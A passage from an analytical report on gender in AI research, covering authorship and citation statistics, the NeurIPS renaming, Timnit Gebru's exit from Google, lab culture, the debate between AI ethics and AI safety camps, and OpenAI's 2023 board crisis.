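If each author independently has a 13.8% chance of being a woman, the chance that a paper has at least one woman author is 26% with two authors and 52% with five. Papers with a woman author therefore tend to have more authors, and large teams may choose different topics.

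Newer data show the same broad pattern. Nakajima, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science*, classified 394,432 papers by the gender of the first author, who usually does most of the work, and the last, who usually leads the group. At least one of the two was a woman in 38% of papers on how people use computers, 23% of those on AI and 14% of those on hardware. In the study of human language by computer, the field that produced today's chatbots, women made up 22% of authors at the three main conferences between 1979 and 2021, according to Zhang, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?*

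*Gender Disparities in Contributions, Leadership, and Collaboration* (Cynthia, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) examined 384 articles by mixed-gender teams in a software journal. AI and data were the subject of 22.4% of the articles with a male first author and 12.4% of those with a female first author. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about 1% of samples. But the researchers sorted the articles into 13 areas, and the chance of finding at least one such gap among 13 is about 15%.

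The difference may start before people have jobs. The University of Manchester's *The AI Thesis Network* looked at UK doctoral theses from 2000 to 2020. Women wrote a much smaller share of AI theses than of other theses, even in fields that were otherwise fairly balanced. This is hard to reconcile with Nesta's finding that in biology and astrophysics women wrote a larger share of AI papers than of other papers.

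WIRED and the company Element AI found that women were about 12% of the contributors to three leading machine learning conferences in 2017, including the one now called NeurIPS. FAccT, a smaller conference on fairness and accountability, has a reputation for including more women. Women wrote two of its best-known papers, the *Gender Shades* audit of face recognition and a 2021 critique of large language models called "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". But two papers can't establish the share of women among all FAccT authors. FAccT also attracts lawyers and social scientists, so a higher share of women there could reflect their disciplines.

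### Whether women choose these topics

Women might study the social effects of AI because the subject interests them more, which would fit the evidence that women tend to prefer working with people. Or supervisors and employers might steer them towards it. Nesta's *How gender diverse is the workforce of AI research?* raises this second possibility, noting that researchers have traditionally considered applied work inferior to basic statistical work. Nakajima and colleagues cite evidence that women are more common in applied areas of computer science, and that faculty think researchers in those areas are less likely to publish, win funding or get tenure.

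Following researchers as they gain control over their own work could show whether women were steered into their subjects or chose them freely. Women who had been steered should move towards core technical subjects once they ran their own groups, while women who had chosen freely should stay where they were or move further away. The medical patents described earlier fit free choice better, since women changed what their teams invented only when they led them. Cynthia and colleagues also found that women helped shape the ideas behind a study at least as often as men did. In the typical article, 78% of the women and 50% of the men had done so. However, women were less likely to supervise, and supervisors often decide what a group works on.

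Frontier labs give researchers less freedom than universities do. An experiment on a large model needs computing power that somebody has to approve, and labs often hire people for a particular project. A lab could double its share of women without changing its research agenda if the same few people still allocated the computing power.

### Whether mixed teams do better science

The strongest evidence for mixed teams comes from medicine. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas*, analysed 6.6 million papers published since 2000. Among papers with more than six authors, 10.2% of those by mixed teams were in the 5% most cited that year, compared with 8.9% of those by single-gender teams. Mixed teams were also more likely to produce novel papers (48% against 44%). A paper counted as novel if it cited unusual combinations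 of journals, so this measure doesn't show whether the work was correct or useful.

Yang and colleagues call their study noncausal. Mixed teams also had more varied expertise, larger networks and members in more countries. The advantage shrank but didn't disappear when the researchers controlled for these differences. They also controlled for each scientist's identity, so better scientists joining mixed teams doesn't fully explain the result.

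The comparison group remains a problem because large single-gender teams are rare in medicine. Women were 42% of these authors, so if teams formed at random, only about 2% of seven-person teams would be all men or all women. Such teams may also be unusual in other ways that affect their work. All-male teams are much less unusual in language AI, where 22% of authors are women and about 17% of seven-person teams would be all male by chance.

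Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on 14,004 papers in language AI and got a different answer. They measured diversity as *B* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is women's share of the team. *B* is zero for a single-gender team and 0.5 for an evenly balanced one. They estimated that a team's diversity changes the logarithm of its citations (plus one) by

0.844*B* − 2.288*B*².

Predicted citations peak at *B* = 0.184, when one gender makes up about 10% of the team. Taken literally, the formula predicts about 14% fewer citations for a gender-balanced team than for a team of one gender.

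The supposedly ideal ratio reported by Zhang and colleagues is a poor literal guide for managers. Most papers in the field have two to four authors, and one person can be 10% of a team only if the team has ten members. A paper by one woman and one man gets the maximum diversity score. Larger teams also attract more citations, and Zhang and colleagues allowed for size only by dividing teams into those with fewer than six members and those with six or more. The ratio may therefore partly reflect the advantages of a ten-person team over a six-person one.

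Even within medicine and biology, the results conflict. In *The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used more than 130,000 papers with author contribution statements to separate the people who led each study from those who supported it. In small teams, papers with mixed leadership had less impact. The teams with the most impact had only women leading and only men in support. Reviews of experiments on creativity have found no consistent effect of mixing women and men, according to *Revisiting the Effects of Gender Diversity in Small Groups on Divergent Thinking*. A frontier lab has no good reason to expect better or worse research simply because a team is mixed.

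### Who gets the citations

Citations affect who gets jobs, grants and invitations, at least in universities. To find out whether women receive their share, Nakajima and colleagues replaced each cited paper with a random one from the same country, on the same topic, in a conference or journal of the same rank, and with a similar number of earlier citations. They repeated this 100 times to estimate how many citations women and men would receive if gender made no difference, then compared the estimates with the actual citations.

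Papers with women as both first and last author, or as sole author, received 35,887 citations, 6.3% fewer than the roughly 38,292 the random model predicted. That is a shortfall of about one citation for every nine papers. The shortfall was 9.7% in AI, and about three times as large for conference papers as for journal papers. AI researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences.

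| Subfield | Papers with a woman as first or last author | Citations to papers led only by women, compared with expected |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science applications | 42% | +4.0% |
| Human-computer interaction | 38% | −8.0% |
| Software | 26% | −31.6% |
| Artificial intelligence | 23% | −9.7% |
| Computer vision | 21% | −19.1% |
| Hardware | 14% | −12.1% |
| Computer graphics | 12% | −29.2% |

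The gap tended to be smaller in subfields with a higher share of women, but software was a clear exception. The full data cover only 11 subfields, so chance could easily produce a trend like this.

The citation gap can arise even if men are no more biased than women. Papers led only by men cited papers led only by women 11.3% less than expected, and papers led only by women cited them 9.7% more. These differences are about the same size, but papers led only by men made three-quarters of all the citations, so they affected the total much more. This is one of the few cases where the harm appears to come from the imbalance itself rather than from a difference between women and men.

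The method can't measure the quality of a paper, so it can't prove that women deserved the missing citations. Topics can also differ in ways the classification is too coarse to pick up. And the results provide very little evidence about China, one of the two leading countries in AI, because software is poor at inferring gender from Chinese names. Authors based in China fell from 16% of the original data to under 2% of those with an assigned gender.

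*Voices of Her* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a study of 78,000 AI researchers, found that women had fewer citations than men overall, but not at every career stage. Career length may explain part of the difference. Researchers also tended to write papers with others of their own gender.

### Who writes the code

*Exploring the Role of Women in Hugging Face Organizations* (Tubella Salinas, González and Martínez-Fernández, 2025) examines 192 groups on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The researchers used a language model to guess the gender of the groups' 14,988 members from their names and locations. The model identified 12% of all members as women, or 17% of those whose gender it could guess. It identified no women in 88 of the groups.

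Women's share of the recorded work was even lower. Of 5,274 saved changes to the groups' most popular models, women made 4.3% and men 83.4%. Bots made more changes than women did. Women may do less of the technical work, or they may do work that these records don't capture, such as planning an experiment. A few very active people can also dominate such counts.

The share of women in a group was not detectably correlated with downloads of its top model (r = −0.03). With 192 groups, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.17 to 0.11. The study therefore rules out a strong link, but not one as weak as the correlations below 0.1 found in larger reviews of team diversity. Downloads also reflect a model's age and its owner's fame, and many people who work on a model don't belong to the group that publishes it.

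The groups included the Hugging Face pages of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. But a page's member list doesn't reliably show who built a model, and several of these companies never post their most capable models on the site.

Inside a lab, credit takes the form of promotion, pay, computing power and a prominent place on a project. When women at OpenAI complained in their memo about work behind the scenes, they were writing about this kind of credit. Outsiders sometimes add to the problem. In December 2023 the *New York Times* published a list of a dozen people behind the modern AI movement, all of them men. Critics pointed out that it omitted Fei-Fei Li, whose ImageNet collection of labelled pictures helped start the boom in deep learning. If 18% of the candidates were women, a random list of 12 would have no women about 9% of the time, so Li's absence is better evidence of a problem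 than the fact that all 12 were men.

### The conference that changed its name

The field's leading conference, Neural Information Processing Systems, used the abbreviation NIPS for three decades. Some attendees made crude jokes about it, and in 2017 somebody gave an unofficial side event a matching acronym. Critics said this made women feel like intruders at an event they needed to attend for their careers. Defenders of the name replied that it was innocent and well known, and that changing it would do nothing about bad behaviour.

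In 2018 the organisers of the NIPS machine learning conference polled past participants about changing its name. About 44% of the women who answered and 28% of the men supported a new name, and in October the board decided to keep the old one. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, organised a petition against the decision, and prominent men in the field supported a change. In November the board adopted the abbreviation NeurIPS.

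More women voters would not have changed the poll's outcome, since support would have been only about 36% even if half the respondents had been women. The board gave way because a determined minority, with allies of both sexes, kept arguing. This suggests that women in AI could influence their field's institutions even when there were few of them, at least when the argument was public and the question cost nobody any money.

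### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. Gebru and her co-authors had warned that large language models use a lot of energy and absorb prejudice from the text they learn from. Google managers had told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff.

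Both sides agree that Gebru then set conditions for staying, including an explanation of who had reviewed the paper and how. According to Google, she said she would leave if the company did not meet them, so it accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks, and that it left out relevant research on reducing the problems it described. Gebru said she had offered to discuss a leaving date after her holiday, but that Google fired her by immediately cutting off her access. Google justified the immediate exit by citing an email in which she had told a group for women and their allies that the company's diversity efforts were pointless.

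Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for how Gebru's departure had led some staff to question their place at Google. Two months later the company dismissed Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files outside the company. Mitchell had been searching her emails for evidence that Google had treated Gebru unfairly.

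Gebru, who is Black, saw her treatment as part of a wider pattern in how Google treated Black women. The email about diversity makes it hard to separate gender and race from the dispute. But Google also had a commercial reason to dislike the paper, which criticised a technology central to the company's plans. That month, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for research on sensitive topics and had asked researchers on at least three papers not to present its technology in a negative light.

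Google also dismissed a man, Satrajit Chatterjee, in 2022 after he tried to publish a rebuttal of the company's research on using AI to design computer chips. Google said that the rebuttal did not meet its standards and that it had dismissed him for cause. The two cases differ too much to show how much gender mattered in either, but being a man did not guarantee a researcher the freedom to criticise Google's work.

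### Complaints of harassment

In December 2017 the statistician Kristian Lum published an account of sexual harassment by established researchers at academic conferences, which prompted others in machine learning to describe similar experiences. In February 2023, *TIME* reported allegations of sexual misconduct in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has supplied AI safety with many of its researchers and much of its money. The reporter, Charlotte Alter, spoke to more than 30 people. Seven women described harassment, coercion or sexual assault. Some said that the overlap between work, housing and dating in these circles made it risky to complain about influential men.

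Julia Wise replied for the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which organises many of the movement's events, that the article misrepresented how the team handled such cases. She said the team had already acted in some cases, such as by banning the accused man, while in others it had offered help and received no answer, or had not known about the incident. One man described in the article identified himself, apologised and resigned from the board of a leading charity in the movement. A month later, Bloomberg reported that eight women had alleged sexual misconduct in the overlapping social circles around AI safety in the San Francisco Bay Area.

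These reports show that women made serious complaints, but they don't show how common harassment is. Journalists look for people with something to report, so seven or eight accounts can't show whether the problem is worse in AI than in law, medicine or the rest of the technology industry. Most of the incidents took place in a social scene rather than at a frontier lab.

At least one public complaint concerns a lab. The *Financial Times* reported in 2022 that a former DeepMind employee had accused the company of mishandling a sexual misconduct complaint against a senior researcher, which took almost a year to resolve. DeepMind said it had investigated and dismissed the man without severance pay.

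Evidence from other workplaces suggests that the imbalance could make such cases more likely. In *Sexual Harassment of Women* (2018), the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that harassment is more common where men outnumber women, especially in positions of power, and where an organisation seems to tolerate it. Tolerance was the strongest predictor, so a lab's leaders could reduce the risk well before hiring many more women.

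### Long hours, secrecy and money

Frontier labs have become more demanding as competition has grown. WIRED reported in mid-2025 that OpenAI was largely shutting down for a week to let staff recover, after many had worked 80 hours a week. In October 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described researchers and executives at several leading companies working 80 to 100 hours a week. One of them, Madhavi Sewak of Google DeepMind, said everyone was working all the time, with no natural stopping point.

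Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote about helping to build its coding agent, Codex, in seven weeks. He cut short his paternity leave to join the project. Most nights he worked until 11 or midnight, then got up with a newborn at 5:30 and was in the office by 7. He remembered it as some of the most rewarding work of his career. This schedule is clearly hard on fathers too, but a new mother recovering from a birth may not be able to choose it.

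Labs also discourage criticism in ways that apply to everybody. Vox revealed in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from the promise. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about dangers. Six signed anonymously. The other seven were all men, though that would happen by chance about a quarter of the time if 18% of potential signatories were women.

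Disputes like Gebru's have continued, and the people involved are often men. In December 2025, WIRED reported that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI after complaining to colleagues that its economic research was turning into advocacy for the company. OpenAI denied suppressing unwelcome findings. The *Financial Times* had reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had started to delay some of its papers for six months to keep its ideas from rivals.

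This supports the view that speed, secrecy and money shape the labs more than gender does. Competition explains why hours got longer and publishing rules got tighter in the 2020s, while women's share of technical staff changed by only a few percentage points. It also explains why labs with quite different leaders have changed in similar ways.

A rule that applies to everyone can still be harder on some people than others. An 80-hour week probably pushes out more mothers than fathers, leaving the decisions to those who remain. Women also find it harder to complain when there are few of them. If a team of 15 has two women, colleagues will probably guess that one of them wrote any anonymous complaint about how the team treats women.

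## Has it shaped the debate over AI safety?

Gender has probably affected who gets heard in the debate over AI safety, but nobody has shown that it determines which dangers researchers or labs take seriously. The debate has two main camps. People in AI ethics work mostly on present harms such as bias, exploitation and abuse, while people in AI safety try to keep advanced systems under control and prevent catastrophe. Many of the best-known AI ethicists are women, and men wrote most of the famous warnings about catastrophe.

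The gender imbalance has led to two opposite accusations. Some critics say a mostly male field worries about speculative disasters and neglects the people AI is already hurting. Others say overconfident men run the labs and don't take the possibility of disaster seriously enough.

### The charge that catastrophe crowds out present harms

The dispute became much more public in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May, the heads of three frontier labs signed the statement on extinction. In August, *Rolling Stone* published "These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI", a profile of Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini, Safiya Noble, Rumman Chowdhury and Seeta Peña Gangadharan. All five are women of colour who had spent years documenting the harm that algorithms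 do to people with little power.

Kate Crawford had made a similar complaint in 2016. Her New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, called worry about superintelligence a distraction. People still make this complaint. Kim (2026), in *AI’s Anti-Woman Problem*, urges policymakers who are starting to take AI safety seriously not to neglect bias against women. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) describes how women in the US now encounter AI systems when they look for a job, a loan or medical care, and how a free app can make fake sexual images of them in minutes.

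Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the fullest version of the charge in a 2024 paper, summarised in *The TESCREAL Bundle* by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The two that matter most here are transhumanism, the view that we should use technology to overcome human limits, and longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should weigh very heavily in what we do now.

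The argument has four main steps:

1. The seven movements share people, ideas and funders, and they have driven the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can.
2. Transhumanism grew out of 20th-century eugenics, and discriminatory attitudes from that tradition, including sexism, remain common among people trying to build AGI.
3. Followers care so much about an enormous future population that they treat harm to people alive today as minor.
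4. They therefore build systems that hurt marginalised groups and concentrate power, and they use talk of safety to avoid being held responsible.

Torres, a former longtermist, explained the third step in a 2023 discussion with Gebru, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* By one estimate, 10⁵⁸ people could live in the future, compared with 1.3 billion people in severe poverty today. If you simply multiply probabilities by numbers of people, cutting the chance of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would be worth 10¹⁸ lives. That is over 100 million times the number of people now alive, so almost any present harm looks small by comparison.

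As an example of the dismissal she objects to, Gebru cited an answer Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave when CNN asked him about her concerns over language models. Hinton said that the concerns of the critics Google had pushed out were less existentially serious than the idea of AI becoming smarter than people and taking over. Gebru said he had called her concerns "minuscule" compared with his, which is stronger than what he said, though he did rank them lower.

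Gender plays only a small part in the written argument, where sexism is one of five prejudices. It is more prominent in the discussion, where Gebru described the founding of OpenAI as "Saviorism by this really homogeneous group of people". Torres gave three reasons for leaving longtermism, and the first was starting to read scholars who weren't white men. The other two were weaknesses in the philosophical arguments and the history of utopian movements that turned violent, both of which a white man could also have pointed out.

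### Whether it matters who makes the argument

The case for worrying about an AI catastrophe doesn't depend on longtermism. If AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone within a few decades, the expected number of deaths among the roughly eight billion people alive today would be 80 million, about half of them women and girls. Somebody who gives no weight to future people should still care about that. Critics who call the risk speculative are in effect saying that the probability is far below 1%, or that nobody can estimate it. The main disagreement is about this probability, and the gender of the people on each side doesn't settle it.

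The source of a claim matters more when outsiders can't check it. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe are mostly judgements, and people who read the same books and go to the same parties may make the same mistakes. Their errors would be correlated, like the share prices in the Norwegian study, so each extra forecaster would add less information. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred forecasters provide about as much information as two independent ones. This is a good reason to want a more varied safety field, but it also applies to the critics, who cite and work with each other too.

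The TESCREAL label also does not fully explain who worries about extinction from AI. Gebru says that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, did not belong to the bundle when she knew them in earlier years. She attributes Bengio's change of mind to conversations with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. But she says that Bengio's brother, who managed her at Google, holds the opposite view, which suggests that even two men from the same family and profession can disagree about the risk.

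In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative and objects that it treats several different philosophies as a single movement. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. Both critics belong to or write for the communities they are defending. But Seth Lazar, a philosopher of AI who does not speak for those communities, also called the idea highly polemical and said it ignores many other strands in the history of AI.

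According to the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose, but nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. This argument should appeal to both camps, because many safety researchers also think that nobody knows how to verify that such a system is safe. Those researchers disagree with Gebru and Torres about why people want to build AGI, and some of them work at companies that are trying to build it.

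### Women and men on both sides

Women hold influential positions in work on catastrophic risk. Beth Barnes founded METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Katja Grace led the best-known survey of AI researchers' views on extinction risk. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US government's AI Safety Institute. The arguments therefore convince some women as well as men, though these examples don't show what share of the field is female.

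Men also make the ethicists' case. In *Resolving the battle of short‑ vs. long‑term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) name five prominent critics of the 2023 warnings, all women: Gebru, Noble, Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Deb Raji. But two of the three people whose objections they describe in most detail are men. Ryan Calo said that if AI threatens humanity, it is by worsening inequality and the quality of information. Mark Riedl argued that research money and attention are limited, so talk of extinction implies that other harms don't matter.

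Gender can't explain the disagreement between Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, three men who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Hinton and Bengio later warned that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed such fears as absurd.

### Whether the two concerns compete

Riedl's objection depends on the assumption that attention to one danger comes at the expense of the other. The Future of Life Institute (2018) had already disputed this, saying that funding for both immediate and long-term safety was growing, with little overlap between the two, and that the two problems attract different kinds of people, so few researchers would leave one for the other. The institute had an interest in that conclusion, and its claim about funding is several years old.

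In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how headlines about AI catastrophe affect public opinion. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK, participants who read the headlines became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Participants remained more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument. It is weaker evidence about politicians and funders, who have to divide a limited budget.

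Sætra and Danaher think that both camps could learn from ordinary risk management, which defines risk as the probability of an event combined with its consequences. They class AI bias as a very likely but less severe risk, and extinction as an unlikely but extremely severe one. A company would manage both kinds of risk. A chemicals firm, for example, has to prevent spills this year while planning for the possibility that its whole business will become unviable. Managers can tolerate each risk, treat it, transfer it to somebody else or stop the activity that causes it.

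The two concerns can also share remedies. Sætra and Danaher mention algorithm audits and bans on military uses of AI, which the researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas had suggested as areas for cooperation. An auditor with access to a model could test it for both bias and dangerous abilities, using different tests for each.

The camps disagree about the numbers that go into the table, which weakens this approach. Some critics also reject the exercise, because they see talk of extinction as a way for powerful people to gain more power. Bender said that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms. Sætra and Danaher accept that a shared table is unlikely to satisfy anyone who holds this view.

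Some positions fall between the camps. Müller and Spielkamp write in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, takes both current and long-term risks seriously. They object to debating AI as a saviour or an existential threat without asking who is responsible for it.

### Who gets heard

Gender might affect how much attention arguments about AI safety get, even if the arguments themselves don't depend on it. *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (October 2026), from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, combines a survey of more than 5,000 US adults with an analysis of more than 78,000 American news articles about AI. Headlines named men 14.6 times as often as women, and articles cited men as experts 4.3 times as often.

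These ratios are easier to compare with other figures as percentages. Women made up

1 / (1 + 14.6) ≈ 6.4%

of the people named in headlines and about 19% of the experts cited. The share of experts is close to women's share of OpenAI's technical staff in 2024 (18%), so journalists may have been quoting women roughly in proportion to their numbers in technical work. The share in headlines is much lower than that, and about half of women's share of founding positions at the best-known labs (12%).

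Fame could explain the difference. Suppose that two-thirds of the names in headlines belong to a few famous men such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and that women make up 19% of the rest. Women would then be 6.3% of all the names, almost exactly what the study found. In that case, the imbalance in headlines would come mainly from who runs the labs, and editors could do little about it while reporting on the same companies.

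Working for a technology company also seems to help people get into the news. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* examined news mentions of the 150 most cited AI scholars in the UK and the US. The ten most mentioned scholars received over 70% of the mentions in each country. The 16% of scholars with ties to industry received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. On average, then, a scholar with industry ties appeared in the news about ten times as often as one without.

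Scholars' links to industry, or lack of them, could explain part of the ethicists' complaint. Gebru, Noble and Buolamwini all criticise the industry from outside it, and Tech Policy Press describes reporting that names industry insiders as AI experts but leaves academics and campaigners unnamed. A man in the same position might also struggle to be heard. Separating the effect of gender from that of industry ties would require comparing women and men with similar jobs, fame and opinions. Neither the Shorenstein ratios nor the figures on industry ties include that comparison.

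Who decides what gets published also matters. The TESCREAL paper appeared in the journal *First Monday*. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the introduction to a special issue of that journal on AI and power, in which Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that the money and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their own mainstream publications. This explanation is also based on power, and it would apply to critics of either gender.

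### The opposite charge

The second accusation is that male overconfidence leads labs to underestimate the danger. It draws mostly on evidence from finance. In *Boys Will Be Boys* (2001), Brad Barber and Terrance Odean studied the accounts of more than 35,000 US households with a discount broker. Men traded 45% more than women, and trading lowered men's returns by 2.65 percentage points a year, compared with 1.72 for women. Barber and Odean concluded that the men were too sure of their own judgement.

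The Shorenstein survey found a similar pattern in AI when it asked people whether they recognised senior figures in the industry, some of whom were invented. According to International Business Times UK's *Men More Likely to Bluff About AI Knowledge* (2026), 53% of the men claimed to recognise the invented figures. Women were less likely to do so, though the gap between men and women in factual knowledge of AI was much smaller.

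Self-reports of AI use may have the same problem. More women than men told the Shorenstein researchers that they had never used AI, but desktop browsing records showed no significant difference in use between women and men. Some of the survey gap could therefore come from how people report their own use, although desktop records miss phone use.

A survey in which ordinary Americans bluffed is weak evidence about executives who decide whether to release a model. The founders of the main labs also haven't dismissed the risk of catastrophe. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. If founders like Altman are overconfident, it must be about their ability to manage the danger.

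The two charges predict different things:

| | Men overrate catastrophe | Men are overconfident about avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of more women on attention to catastrophe | Decrease | Increase |
| Effect of more women on attention to present harms | Increase | No clear prediction |
| Effect of more women on the speed of releases | Depends on the harm | Slower |

Anyone who blames male leaders both for taking extinction too seriously and for not taking it seriously enough needs to say which leaders they mean in each case. Both claims could be true of different men, such as safety researchers who worry too much and executives who worry too little, but not of the same people making the same decision. If critics don't specify whom they mean, no evidence could count against the two claims together.

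Female AI specialists are much more concerned than male specialists about bias and the misuse of data, which fits the first charge. But no good survey compares how likely the two groups think a catastrophe is, so the predictions in the first row of the table remain untested.

### Women in the safety field

Nobody has a reliable count of women in AI safety. The best-documented related group is the effective altruism movement, where many safety researchers started. The research group Rethink Priorities surveyed more than 3,500 people in the movement in 2022 and found that about 29% were women and 66% were men.

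Most people in the movement don't work on AI, so the share in AI safety could be quite different. If the movement's women and men were equally likely to go into it, women would make up about 31% of those who did. If women were half as likely, they would make up

(0.29 × 0.5) / (0.29 × 0.5 + 0.66) ≈ 18%,

the same as their share of OpenAI's technical staff in 2024. Safety researchers could therefore be noticeably more mixed than the people whose models they study, or no different.

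The field began with few women. Six men wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), the paper that did most to turn worries about accidents into a research programme. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later helped found Anthropic.

Women have since led safety work at some of the labs. Lilian Weng ran OpenAI's safety systems team until late 2024. In early 2024, Google DeepMind put Anca Dragan, a robotics professor, in charge of AI safety and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). At Anthropic, Amanda Askell has led the work on Claude's character. But men took two of Anthropic's other main safety posts in 2024. Jan Leike joined to lead an alignment team, and co-founder Jared Kaplan became responsible scaling officer, overseeing the company's safety policy. OpenAI also chose a man, Chris Lehane, as its head of global affairs that year.

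By September 2026 OpenAI's safety chief was a woman, Saachi Jain. That month, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quoted her as saying that a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. This shows that a team led by a woman can produce findings that stop a release, but not that a man in the same job would have reported anything different.

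Women may be more likely to advise labs than to make decisions for them. They held four of the eight seats on OpenAI's well-being council, compared with one of the four on the safety committee of OpenAI's board in 2024 and two of the seven on Anthropic's board in 2026. The council had no power to stop OpenAI's plans for adult content, and Ryan Beiermeister, who opposed the plans from inside the company, couldn't stop them either.

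Women held four of the eight advisory seats (50%) and three of the 11 deciding ones (27%). This difference could be chance: if the seven women were assigned to the 19 seats at random, at least four would end up on the advisory council about 30% of the time. The council also drew on psychology and medicine, where women are much more common than in AI. That labs tend to give women advisory rather than deciding roles is therefore only a suspicion, and testing it would require a count across all the labs.

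### OpenAI's board crisis

In November 2023, two women were among the four directors on OpenAI's six-member nonprofit board who voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, also voted to dismiss him. The remaining directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the board's chair, whom the four also removed from the board. The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it.

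The board made Mira Murati interim chief executive, then replaced her within days. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Altman was back in charge after five days.

Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that Altman had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach unfavourably with Anthropic's. In *The Economist* that month, Toner and McCauley, another former director, argued that their experience showed AI companies can't govern themselves under pressure to make profits, and called for regulation.

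OpenAI disputed that safety was the reason for the dismissal. In March 2024 it reported that WilmerHale, the law firm it had hired to review the decision, had concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The two accounts partly overlap, because a board's distrust of what its chief executive says about safety testing is also a safety concern.

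Much of the evidence against Altman came from two senior insiders, a man and a woman. Sutskever testified in 2025, in a lawsuit brought by Musk, that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He said that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. After Altman's dismissal, both signed the staff letter calling for his return, and Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the dismissal.

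The OpenAI board's vote to remove Altman doesn't show whether gender mattered. Both women voted to remove him, but so did two of the four men, and four directors picked at random from the six would include both women 40% of the time. The women also differed from Altman and Brockman in ways that probably mattered more than gender. Neither woman worked for OpenAI, and all three outside directors (Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo) voted to remove him. Toner and McCauley also had connections to effective altruism, whose members tend to worry about AI catastrophe. A man with the same background and no job at the company might well have voted as they did.

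The staff letter doesn't show a difference between women and men either. According to a commentary reproduced by Simon Fraser University, more than 75% of the 702 employees who had signed it were men. But they made up 94% of the company's 750 employees, so their gender mix was bound to resemble that of the whole staff. The 48 people who hadn't signed could have been mostly women or mostly men. Staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because the crisis threatened a deal in which they expected to sell some of their shares.

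The interim board had three members, all white men: D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats, while D'Angelo, who had voted with them, kept his. Commentators were right that this looked bad, but Sutskever lost his seat too, and the two new members could easily both have been men by chance. If each new member had a 15% chance of being a woman, which matches women's share of board seats at California's AI companies, both would be men 72% of the time.

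In March 2024 OpenAI added three women to its board, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, and Altman rejoined. In less than four months, women's share of the seats had fallen from 33% to zero and then risen to 43%.

The crisis is more informative about power. Toner and McCauley were part of the board majority that voted to remove Sam Altman, but staff and investors forced a reversal within a week. Women on a board can change its decision without changing what the company does if staff and investors refuse to go along.

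### Comparing the labs

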